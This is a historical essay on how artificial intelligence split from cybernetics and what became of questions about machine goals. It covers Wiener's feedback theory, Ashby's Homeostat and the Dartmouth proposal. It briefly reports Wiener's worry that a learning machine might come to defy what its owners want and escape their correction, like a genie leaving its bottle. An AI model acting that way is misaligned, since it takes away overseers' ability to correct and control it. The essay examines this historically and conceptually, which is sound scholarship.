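# The split between cybernetics and symbolic AI, and what became of the question of machine purpose

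## Cybernetics, symbolic AI and three questions about machine purpose

Cybernetics and artificial intelligence (AI) are two research programs of the mid-twentieth century that tried to explain intelligent behavior in terms that apply to both machines and living things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, the older of the two, in the late 1940s. He and his colleagues asked how an animal or a machine steers itself toward a goal, and how such machines would affect society. The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when John McCarthy, an assistant professor at Dartmouth College, used it in a proposal for a summer workshop. By the end of the 1960s, AI had laboratories at leading American universities, and cybernetics had lost prominence.

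The claim at issue is that AI's founders left behind cybernetics and its concern with machines' goals. On this view, once researchers treated intelligence as manipulating symbols and solving set problems, they stopped asking where a machine's goals come from and whether people could stop a machine that pursued the wrong ones.

The departure from cybernetics is not much in doubt, because McCarthy, one of those who left, described it in a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He recalled inventing the name "artificial intelligence" partly to "escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics' concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. These reasons concern method and temperament, not goals. A researcher can drop a method but keep the worry about goals that went with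 it, or lose that worry for reasons unrelated to method.

Other writers have made similar-sounding but weaker complaints about AI's performance and techniques, which could be right even if the claim about goals is false. Mira and Delgado (2006), in *A Cybernetic View of Artificial Intelligence*, list neglect of the cybernetic pioneers among the possible causes of AI's modest results after fifty years. The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan (2018), quoted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, observed that Wiener's agenda of statistics, pattern recognition and control theory had come to dominate under McCarthy's label, "artificial intelligence".

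### Cybernetics and negative feedback

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948), reprinted in an introductory Open University course, Wiener described its aim as finding what automatic machines and the human nervous system have in common and building one theory to cover both.

The central idea is negative feedback, which uses the measured gap between a system's present state and a target state to reduce that gap. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting on the dial, and turns the heating on when the room is too cold. A heater on a timer, by contrast, runs for an hour every morning no matter how warm the room is. Both devices serve a human purpose, but only the thermostat's action depends on how far the room is from the target.

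A household thermostat only switches on and off, but a finer device could heat or cool a room in proportion to the gap *e* = *r* − *x* between the target temperature *r* and the present temperature *x*. If it changes the temperature by *k* × *e* after each reading, the new gap is (1 − *k*) × *e*. With a target of 20 degrees, a room at 16 and *k* = 0.5, the gap shrinks from 4 degrees to 2, then to 1, then to a half. With *k* = 2.5, the room rises to 26 degrees, drops to 11, and swings more widely at each correction. Whether the device reaches its target therefore depends on the size of *k*. This kind of theory helps the designer choose *k* well, which doesn't require asking whether 20 degrees was the right target.

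Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the field's first important paper to the wartime attempt by Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor. The device had to work out, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, so the natural mathematics for the problem was that of continuous change over time.

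The leading researchers in cybernetics came from several fields. Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist at Harvard Medical School. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, an analog machine that kept its own variables in balance. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described nerve cells as binary switches.

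The boundary between cybernetics and symbolic AI is not sharp, because cybernetics included logic and digital switching from early on. *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the early history of AI, recounts that McCulloch and Pitts held that real neurons were equivalent to statements in formal logic, and that John von Neumann borrowed their vocabulary when he described the architecture of the modern computer in 1945. The contrast between continuous variables and symbols is strong, but it is one of emphasis.

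### Symbolic AI and the manipulation of symbols

Symbolic AI describes intelligence as programs that operate on symbol structures, mainly by search and inference. For example, if every shop on the street shuts on Sunday and the bakery is a shop on the street, then the bakery shuts on Sunday. Someone who has never seen the bakery can draw this conclusion, and so can a program with no information about bread. The program needs only a rule that adds "c is B" whenever its memory holds "every A is B" and "c is A". It derives new symbols from stored ones, without measuring anything or gradually closing a gap between a measurement and a target.

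Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders, gave the most careful definition. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) defines symbols as physical patterns that combine into structures called expressions. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that any such system, if large enough, can be organized to show general intelligence.

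The typical machine of symbolic AI was a theorem-proving program. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon devised at the end of 1955, treated reasoning as a tree whose branches were sequences of possible operations, and it used rules of thumb to prune branches that looked unpromising. Pruning matters because such trees grow quickly. If ten operations are available at every step, there are a million sequences six steps long. The mathematics therefore deals with discrete structures and counting possibilities, and the typical failure is running out of time or memory, whereas a badly tuned thermostat fails by swinging above and below its target.

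Four people led the program in its first generation. McCarthy named it, founded MIT's AI laboratory with Marvin Minsky, and later founded Stanford's. Minsky had experimented with neural networks before he turned to symbols. Newell and Simon built their laboratory at what became Carnegie Mellon University.

The two groups also looked for intelligence in different places. According to the Open University's *Cybernetics and Symbolic AI*, cyberneticians focused on what people share with animals, such as activity and purposeful behavior, while the founders of symbolic AI focused on human thought at its most abstract and took board games, above all chess, as a key test. The Dartmouth proposal fits this description. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, quotes its aims as making machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.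 These aims all concern abilities rather than purpose, which cyberneticians had wanted to explain.

This is the best reason to take the claim seriously, but purpose did not drop out of the definitions altogether. Newell and Simon measured a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends" in the face of difficulty and variation. Somebody has to state the end before the measuring begins, and the researcher then studies how well the program achieves it. Cybernetics also started from supplied goals, although a concern with goals might get lost this way. The designer of the thermostat chose *k*, and that target is a given in the feedback equations, just as the theorem is a given for the search program. So if cyberneticians worried more about bad targets, the equations alone cannot explain why.

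### Three questions that "machine purpose" can mean

People who discuss machine purpose may be asking any of three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving between them.

**The possibility question** is whether a machine can have a purpose at all. It depends on what "purpose" means and which explanations science should allow. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) answered yes for a target-seeking torpedo and no for a clock, because a clock's movement, though orderly, is not directed toward a final condition. Their answer depends on their definition of purpose, which a critic could reject. Not all AI researchers rejected this kind of view, however. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if one does so conservatively.

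**The specification question** is whether the purpose put into a machine is the one people want. Wiener (1960) gave it its classic form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, where he warned against giving a machine only a "colorful imitation" of the purpose we really desire. The answer depends on whether what people wrote down, or set on a dial, matches what they would have endorsed had they seen the results, not on the machine's inner life.

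**The control question** is whether people can understand and correct a machine's action in time. They may fail because they have no means of intervening, or because they have the means but do not know they should use it. Wiener stressed the second problem. He argued that if a machine works faster than its operators can follow, their criticism may come too late, even though they could eventually have understood every step.

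The specification question can be answered without settling the possibility question, as a thermostat set to the wrong temperature shows. Suppose someone means to set it to 20 degrees but sets it to 30. The thermostat works correctly and heats the room to 30 degrees. Two people in the room may disagree about whether it makes sense to say that a thermostat has a purpose, but they can still agree that the setting is wrong.

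The control question has not come up yet either, because the occupants can feel the heat and turn the dial. In a greenhouse that nobody visits until Monday, the same error kills the seedlings. Control can also fail when the specification is correct. A jammed relay, for example, may keep the heating on all weekend even though the dial is rightly set to 20. In practice, though, the two questions are connected. A badly chosen goal is a nuisance that people can correct if they are able to watch the machine and stop it. Otherwise, the goal has to be chosen well at the start. Wiener's warning about imitation purposes applies expressly to machines that we cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started.

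The same distinctions hold for a program that manipulates symbols. If a clerk mistypes a formula, a theorem prover may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Specification errors are therefore possible in symbolic AI and easy to describe. The claim holds only if researchers stopped looking for these errors or stopped thinking them important.

### What would count for and against the claim

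The clearest evidence for the claim would be that the specification and control questions disappear from AI researchers' papers, programs and debates after the split. Their absence from a few technical papers would not be enough, since most technical papers in any field don't discuss whether their goals are worth having. The evidence would also need to show that the people who went on to found AI had discussed these questions, or at least knew of them, and then dropped them from their work. If engineers who kept to feedback and continuous variables discussed whether their targets were good ones just as little in 1970, then the use of symbols does not explain the omission.

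The possibility question, whether machines can have purposes, needs separate treatment because a field may stop debating a question once it has been answered. Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as settled by cybernetics before AI began. If AI researchers stopped debating it because they accepted the cyberneticians' answer, they hardly abandoned the question.

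One kind of counter-evidence would be that the questions persisted in another vocabulary. Counting uses of the word "goal" would not settle this, because many of the goals in problem-solving programs are subgoals that the program forms on the way to something else. The relevant goal is the top-level one, which people give a system or train it toward. AI researchers often call this an objective, the formal target that a system optimizes. It might be an evaluation function (a formula that scores positions in a game), a utility function or a reward. A programmer who adjusts an evaluation function so that high scores go with won games is asking a specification question, but a narrow one, because nobody doubts that the program should win. The new vocabulary would count heavily against the claim only if the worry that the goal itself might be wrong survived along with the mathematics.

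The claim would also be wrong, or at least weaker, if researchers neglected the questions for reasons unrelated to symbols. The Open University's *Conclusion* offers four possible reasons for the decline of cybernetics: a multidisciplinary project was hard to sustain, its aims were more theoretical than practical, the computers of the time may have been too weak for it, and competition for funding was intense. None of these involves a decision about goals. Researchers may also have neglected the questions because early AI programs could do little harm. The Logic Theorist produced proofs that a reader could check at leisure, and a mistaken goal would have wasted some computer time.

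If weak machines were the cause, as this last explanation holds, concern should return as machines become more capable, whatever methods they use. The claim that the symbolic approach was the cause implies instead that concern should return when researchers adopt other methods. But greater capability and new methods may arrive together. It would then be impossible to tell from the timing alone which explanation is right, and the reasons that researchers gave at the time would matter more.

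The best sources for those reasons are documents from the period. Newell warned readers that he was "a partisan in some of the history", and McCarthy's account of why he chose the name is a recollection from decades later. McCarthy himself advised historians to look at old grant proposals and funding agencies' memoranda, because a proposal often records what a researcher hoped to accomplish in ways that published papers do not.

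## Purpose explained as feedback, 1943–1954

### From gunnery to a theory of purpose

Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft predictor had to estimate where a bomber would be when the shell reached its height. If the bomber flies at 100 meters a second and the shell takes 20 seconds to climb, the shell has to burst two kilometers ahead of where the bomber was when the gun fired. Multiplying speed by time gives that point only if the pilot flies straight, and a pilot under fire has good reason not to. Pickering writes that the project did not succeed, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior in general in terms of negative feedback.

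Engineers had long used negative feedback. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a short history of feedback control, begins with Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, whose water clock regulated its own water level much as a toilet tank does. In 1788 James Watt added a pair of spinning weights to the steam engine. They swung outward as the engine sped up, which reduced the flow of steam. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Laboratories worked out how to make a telephone amplifier whose performance hardly changed as its vacuum tubes aged. He gave it far more amplification than it needed and used negative feedback to cancel most of that amplification.

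Wiener and Bigelow noticed that such devices can overshoot their target, correct too hard, and miss by more on the other side. According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a doctoral thesis on purpose in biology, they asked Rosenblueth whether any patient does the same when trying to pick up a pencil. He answered at once that there was such a condition, called purpose tremor, and that it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The machine's fault resembled a patient's symptom, which gave the three men some reason to think that one account might cover both.

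### How the 1943 paper divides behavior

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is seven pages long and contains no equations. Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with the rule of studying what an object does to its surroundings (its output) and what outside events do to it (its input), while leaving aside its internal structure. Their project depends on this rule because it allows a torpedo and a sailor to belong to the same class if their outputs depend on their inputs in the same way, even though a torpedo is mostly metal and a sailor is largely protein.

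The paper then narrows the class of behavior in steps. Behavior is active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.

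"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defended the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to drink, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. The paper suggested that physiologists had made so little progress on voluntary movement because an experimenter who stimulates the motor region of the brain sets off an output pathway but no purpose.

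"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) rejects a view some people had held, that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun works. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because its course depends on where the target is, so if the ship turns, the torpedo turns too. The paper therefore judges whether a machine is purposeful by how it behaves rather than by why someone made it.

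"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" next divides purposeful behavior by whether it uses feedback. Engineers used the word for any arrangement that returns some of a device's output to it as input, including positive feedback, which adds to the original signal. The paper uses it only for negative feedback. It states that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but then describes purposeful behavior without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too quick for any signal from the frog to alter. The two passages appear to contradict each other, but Nahas suggests that the meaning of "feedback" shifts between them. The snake needs a signal from its prey to start the strike, whereas a target-seeking torpedo needs signals until it reaches its target. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for behavior like the torpedo's.

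Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to require a later event, the goal, to cause an earlier one. Readers disagree about how the paper escapes this problem. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, it shows that purposeful behavior has ordinary present causes that run in a circle, from action to error and back to action. But the paper calls purposefulness "quite independent of causality". Nahas takes this to mean that "purpose" classifies behavior without explaining it, because causes belong to the study of an object's insides, which the paper had set aside. The wording supports his reading. But Rosenblueth and his coauthors also proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement. That is a causal hypothesis, so they seem to have used feedback as an explanation despite what they said about causality.

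The last division separates behavior that requires prediction from behavior that does not. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it without predicting anything. A cat runs toward the place where the mouse will be, which counts as first-order prediction. A person who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and an anti-aircraft gunner has to do the same for the aircraft and the shell. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" offers the guess that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of the difference between people and other mammals.

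Each step up in this classification makes an object better at reaching its goal. But the classification does not distinguish a goal that somebody gave the object from one it arrived at itself, or a goal worth reaching from one that is not.

Little of this was new as philosophy. Nahas traces it to a group of American philosophers and psychologists, including Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry, whose teaching Wiener had followed at Harvard. In 1915 Holt imagined a water creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side and a fin on the other that flaps when light strikes the spot. With one such pair the creature only turns in circles, but with a second, mirrored pair it swims toward the light. Holt held that only then does its behavior refer to something in its environment. By 1917 Perry was discussing the thermostat in the same context. The engineers had a theory of when such an arrangement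 reaches its goal and when it fails to, which these writers lacked.

### A feedback loop worked through

Suppose a torpedo points 10 degrees to one side of a distant ship. Once a second it measures this error, *e*, and turns toward the ship by *k* × *e*, the same rule as in the example of the heated room. Engineers call *k* the gain. Now suppose that the signal is late, so that the torpedo always acts on the error of one second before. The rule becomes

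*e*(next) = *e*(now) − *k* × *e*(one second ago).

Here is the error in degrees over six seconds. A minus sign means the torpedo points to the other side of the ship. In the late cases, the error had been 10 degrees for a second before the start.

| Gain and signal | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5, prompt | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
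| *k* = 2.2, prompt | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 | −24.9 | 29.9 |
| *k* = 0.5, late | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 |
| *k* = 1, late | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| *k* = 1.2, late | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 |

With a prompt signal the torpedo settles on the ship for any gain between 0 and 2, and a gain of exactly 1 removes the whole error in one turn. With the late signal, that same gain of 1 makes it swing from side to side forever. Any gain above 1 makes the swings grow. (To see why, try a solution in which the error multiplies by a constant *z* every second. This gives *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. For *k* above a quarter the two roots are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the swings shrink if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above.)

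In the last row, the torpedo has already gone 2 degrees too far after one second, but it is still acting on the old reading of 10 degrees, so it turns another 12 degrees the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues were describing this when they wrote that poorly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies, meaning that the correction arrives when it adds to the error. They compared it to a patient with cerebellar damage who carries a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills.

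Prediction can help a torpedo follow a moving target. If the ship's direction shifts by 2 degrees every second, the torpedo with a prompt signal and a gain of 0.5 settles into a constant lag of 4 degrees, because correcting half of that error each second just matches the ship's movement. The designer can reduce the lag by raising the gain, but the torpedo may then oscillate if the signal is at all late. Alternatively, the torpedo can add the expected 2 degrees to every turn, much as the cat runs ahead of the mouse. This removes the lag, but only while the ship keeps moving as before. Wiener and Bigelow had already had trouble predicting the paths of bombers for the same reason.

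### A machine that finds its own settings

In all of these cases, somebody has to choose *k*. Ashby's Homeostat, completed in 1948, found workable settings by itself. Ashby took the name from homeostasis, the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon's term for how the body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood pressure within bounds.

The machine, described in Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952), had four units. Each had a pivoted magnet, and the magnet's angle was the variable the unit had to keep near the center. Each unit sent out a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the center, and this current acted on its own magnet and those of the other units. The strength and direction of all these influences together determined whether the four magnets settled or drove each other to the ends of their range.

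Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, which he wired to values from a table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet strayed beyond its limits, the switch moved to another position and changed how that unit responded to the others. This repeated until all four magnets stayed within limits. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations, and Ashby could not have predicted which one the machine would end up with.

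The torpedo illustrates why this works. Suppose that it draws its gain at random from between −2 and 4, and draws again whenever the error passes 30 degrees. With a prompt signal, a third of the possible values lead to the ship. If each draw gets enough time to show its effect, the torpedo will find a good value in three draws on average, without any theory of steering. The method is slow, though, when many loops have to be right at once. Ten such loops that all had to draw a good value together would need 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, draws on average. Random rewiring is thus subject to the same kind of combinatorial explosion as a program that searches a tree of possible proofs.

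Ashby's homeostat comes closer than a thermostat to what Perry meant by purpose. As Nahas explains, Perry doubted that a device that merely restores a balance has ends and means. He looked instead to an animal that tries one action after another, in which a "higher" tendency keeps the attempts going and defines success while the particular actions change. In the homeostat, the limits correspond to the higher tendency and the wiring corresponds to the actions.

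But the homeostat's limits never changed. In 1952 Ashby told a meeting of cyberneticians that an organism's basic task is to keep itself alive, which he compared to keeping the dials on a ship within a certain range. The French philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Georges Canguilhem, both of whom Nahas discusses, thought that cybernetics left out something essential about living things. For Simondon, it was their ability to solve problems by changing their own internal structure. The homeostat is a fairly good answer to that, since it changes its own connections. For Canguilhem, it was an organism's ability to set new norms for itself when circumstances change, which the homeostat could not do. It could search 390,625 arrangements for one that kept its magnets near the center, but if Ashby had put the limits in the wrong place, it would have searched just as persistently for a way to stay within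 them.

### Taylor's objection and the reply

By 1950 cybernetics was famous, and Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, re-examined the definitions in the 1943 paper. The journal Philosophy of Science published his criticism that October, with a reply from two of the paper's three authors.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the definitions in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* cover far too much. The 1943 paper defined behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a still object counts as behaving if other objects move around it. Under its definition of purpose, a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day counts as purposeful, because it has reached a final condition in a definite relation to another event. So does a roulette wheel with a weight fixed to one side. Taylor also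 held that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They accepted the consequence of his objection about the roulette wheel. Nahas notes that they now made room for passive purposeful behavior, with the compass needle and the weighted wheel as examples. On the main issue, they still insisted that an observer must be able to recognize purpose from the act, without speculating about the actor's structure. Their best-known example is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the car is steered by a driver or by a set of sensors and mechanical controls. In a rejoinder, Taylor conceded that they had removed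 some of the difficulties, and he offered his own account, based on desires and beliefs.

The complaint about coverage can be met, but only for the 1943 paper's narrower class of teleological behavior. An observer can find out whether an object is correcting an error by creating one and watching. If someone pushes the hands of the broken clock away from midnight, they stay where they are. The weighted wheel does roll back, but with energy from the person who turned it, so its behavior is passive by the paper's own first division. A torpedo that someone knocks off course turns back under its own power. Active behavior controlled by an error is therefore a real, testable class. The wider class of "purposeful" behavior includes even compass needles, so calling an object's behavior purposeful tells us little about it.

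The idea that an observer can identify the goal from behavior alone is harder to defend. In the car example, readers are told that the car is out to kill the man. A driver who wanted to return the man's hat might follow the same path until the last few meters. Experiments would help here too, such as having the man stop to see whether the car stops, but they can only show which quantity the car is controlling.

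The 1943 paper also has trouble with goals that do not exist. Perry had pointed out decades earlier that someone can hunt for a pin when there is no pin. The paper describes signals from the goal, but a nonexistent pin sends none. Even a thermostat set to 20 degrees gets no signal from that target temperature. The obvious repair is to locate the goal in the device's own setting. *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, a later paper on control theory in psychology, similarly argues that a natural control system can be organized only around the effects that reach its own inputs, and not around whatever an observer sees it accomplish. But this repair gives up the 1943 rule of method, because the setting is inside the object. It is doubtful that the 1943 account of goals could be both workable and purely external.

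Taylor's objection still leaves the question of whose goal it is. The philosopher Hans Jonas, in a passage Nahas cites, later described the problem as a confusion between serving a purpose and carrying one out. A mechanism that replaces a ship's pilot can hold the course as well as he did, but he was holding it in order to get somewhere. The torpedo shows that the distinction has practical consequences. If it homes on propeller noise and the enemy drops a noisy decoy, it turns toward the decoy, even though its feedback loop is working perfectly. The navy wanted it to hit a ship, but nothing in the loop represents a ship. Feedback theory can explain how a machine keeps to its target and why it sometimes oscillates around it, which is enough for the modest sense of purpose that Newell later took cybernetics to have settled. Whether the controlled quantity is the one people care about is a question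 of specification, and observing the loop alone cannot answer it.

### Wiener's warnings before the split

Wiener wrote about the social effects of machines throughout these years. In "A Scientist Rebels", published in The Atlantic Monthly in January 1947, he said he did not expect to publish work "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". The atomic bombs had convinced him of the harm that could follow when scientists work in secret for armies and companies. According to The New York Review of Books, he feared that computers and automatic machinery could lead to even greater disasters in the same hands. He stayed at MIT, which did a great deal of military research, but avoided government and corporate money that might compromise his independence. Most of his colleagues thought him eccentric at best.

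The introduction to *Cybernetics* contains Wiener's fullest economic warning, in a passage that also circulates separately as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. He argued that the first industrial revolution devalued the human arm, because no laborer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The next one would devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions", and leave the average person with nothing to sell that was worth anyone's money. He took this warning to one or two senior people in the CIO, a federation of American labor unions, who listened sympathetically, but nothing came of it. He thought union officials understood wage disputes well but were unprepared for larger issues.

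Wiener did not think that scientists could suppress the new techniques, since trying to would only leave them to the least responsible engineers. He could recommend little beyond informing the public and working in fields remote from war, such as physiology. Some people hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh cybernetics' contribution to the concentration of power, but in 1947 Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

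In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) brought the argument to general readers and warned against "a purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines. He also attacked organizations where all orders come from above and none return, which in his terms are systems without feedback. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes him as guest of honor at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, where he told the managers that automatic factories might arrive too quickly. The second edition of the book, in 1954, was less political. Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, regretted the loss of the first edition's bluntness, but was not surprised that a publisher would prefer another emphasis in the year of the security hearings against the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

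Nearly all of this concerns what owners and generals would do with machines that worked as intended, such as automatic factories that put people out of work. The important exception is "The Machine Age", an essay Wiener wrote for The New York Times in 1949. The newspaper did not publish it, and it remained at MIT for about six decades. In the excerpts that Vice printed when the essay came to light, Wiener discusses machines that learn, and warns that the more independence people give such a machine, the more they risk its "possible defiance" of what they want. Like a genie, he adds, it will not willingly return to its bottle. This is the control question, which learning raises because a machine that changes with experience may come to behave in ways its builder never chose. Because the essay was unpublished, the future founders of AI could hardly have taken it up or ignored it.

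Wiener sounded much calmer a few years later. In "The Future of Automatic Machinery", which the computer scientist Arthur Samuel (1981) dates to 1952, he wrote that the machine's dangers are "not those of an independent will and purpose for existence" but come from our own stupidities and shortcomings, which the machine embodies. Strictly speaking, this is compatible with his earlier statement, because a learning machine could frustrate its owner's wishes without having a will if he had trained it carelessly. Still, his outlook seems to have changed. He had expected the genie to stay out of the bottle, but the later paper says that the age of the machine may be one of the greatest periods of human prosperity.

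According to Samuel, Wiener was calm in 1952 because he believed that computers would remain severely limited, being much bulkier than the brain for the same complexity, and did not expect them to take over translation or speech transcription any time soon. Samuel was not neutral, since he thought Wiener's later writings on automation, particularly the 1960 article, were close to paranoid. But the passage he quotes supports him, because in it Wiener attributes the machine's lack of an independent will to its "much lower level of organization and complexity". If Samuel was right, Wiener's view of the danger depended at least partly on how capable he thought the machines were. His commitment to feedback was the same in 1952 as in 1949.

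## How the Dartmouth organizers set artificial intelligence apart, 1952–1956

### A collection of papers with a modest title

In the summer of 1952 two young mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories under Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Both had already worked on thinking machines. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) that his interest began in September 1948, when he heard speakers at a Caltech symposium compare the brain with the computer. Minsky had helped build a small learning machine out of artificial nerve cells as a senior at Harvard.

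McCarthy spent that summer on a general way of stating problems. Each problem is to find an input *p* that makes a computing machine *M* produce a given output *s*. For example, if *M* multiplies two whole numbers greater than one, and *s* is 391, the answer is 17 and 23. According to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, McCarthy was still arguing in 1956 that every mathematical problem could take this form.

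This resembles a feedback loop in that somebody has to supply *s*, just as somebody has to set the thermostat. But a thermostat's error shows how far the temperature has to change and in which direction. If the machine tries 13 and 31 and gets 403, the excess of 12 doesn't show which pair to try next. The machine has to search, and the difficulty is searching fast enough. McCarthy was not satisfied with this approach to intelligence either.

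Shannon and McCarthy then wrote to researchers asking for papers, which they published in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. Von Neumann wrote about how to get reliable behavior out of unreliable parts, and Minsky and Ashby also contributed. Shannon wanted a title for the book that didn't seem arrogant, and he ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian and was disappointed that so few dealt with making machines behave intelligently. Ashby, a cyberneticist, did refer to intelligence in the title of his paper, "Design for an Intelligence Amplifier".

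### The proposal and the money

McCarthy first approached the Rockefeller Foundation about a summer project in February 1955. In June he and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, who doubted there would be money for anything so visionary. McCarthy spent the rest of the summer at IBM with Nathaniel Rochester, a designer of the company's 701 computer. He, Rochester, Minsky and Shannon finished their proposal on August 31 and sent it two days later.

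*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for funding for a two-month study by ten people. The study would rest on the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal put the total at $13,500, although the items in its budget add up to $13,000, and McCarthy later remembered asking for $15,000. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. Morison explained to McCarthy that his colleagues at the foundation found mathematical models of thought promising in the long run but hard to grasp clearly, which suggested "a modest gamble".

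### McCarthy's explanations of the name

McCarthy explained the name "artificial intelligence" at least three times, always decades later. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), which he wrote from memory, he traced it to his disappointment with *Automata Studies*. He thought Shannon's title had been too modest, so this time he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He gave the same reason in 2006. Neither account mentions Wiener. McCarthy brought up cybernetics and his wish to avoid Wiener only in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, where he called this "one of the reasons" for the name. He probably wrote the review soon after the 1987 account, since the file with his draft has a label that seems to stand for winter 1988 and a date of June 1989.

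McCarthy's notes describe how the workshop came about, while he wrote the review in reply to a historian, J. Schopman, who had listed earlier work that influenced the pioneers of AI. McCarthy said that much of it had influenced him only negatively. That argument gave him some motive to make his distance from Wiener sound greater, or more planned, than it was at the time. He also misremembered the sum he had asked for, and he dated his arrival at Dartmouth to February 1955 in one account and to 1954 in another.

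Even so, the two explanations fit together quite well, because they account for different choices. McCarthy's wish for a bold name explains why he did not settle for "automata studies" again, but not why he passed over "cybernetics", which was bold, famous and already in use for this kind of work. Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training whom Minsky recommended for the workshop, had told a girlfriend in 1950 that cybernetics had been his main interest for four or five years. McCarthy's dislike of analog feedback, and of Wiener as a guru, explains why he wanted another word.

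The proposal contains some evidence from the time for McCarthy's later explanation of the name. It does not explain the name or mention cybernetics or Wiener, but in his own section McCarthy wrote that applying trial and error directly to the relation between what a machine senses and how it moves "will not lead to any very complicated behavior". He wanted to apply trial and error at a higher level, to conjectures stated in a language, and he hoped to design an artificial language in which a machine could refer to itself and to its own progress. This is not quite a criticism of analog feedback, but it is close enough to make the technical part of his explanation believable, while the only evidence for the part about Wiener's personality is McCarthy's own word.

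McCarthy was leaving automata studies as well as cybernetics. He had just co-edited a book on the subject and found the book dull. The historian Ronald Kline's 2011 article on the Dartmouth conference, which drew on unpublished archives, described the relations among cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s as complex. McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" himself, and some of the people it was meant for did not like it. Newell and Simon kept calling their work "complex information processing" for several years. Trenchard More, a student whom Rochester sent to Dartmouth in his place for three weeks, never liked "artificial" or "intelligence".

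### What the organizers kept from cybernetics

Much of the research proposed under the new name was familiar. McCarthy and colleagues listed neuron nets as one of seven topics and credited McCulloch and Pitts, among others, with considerable work on them. They asked how a set of hypothetical neurons could form concepts, and thought the problem needed more theory. Another topic was randomness. They suspected that randomness guided by intuition was the difference between creative and merely competent thinking.

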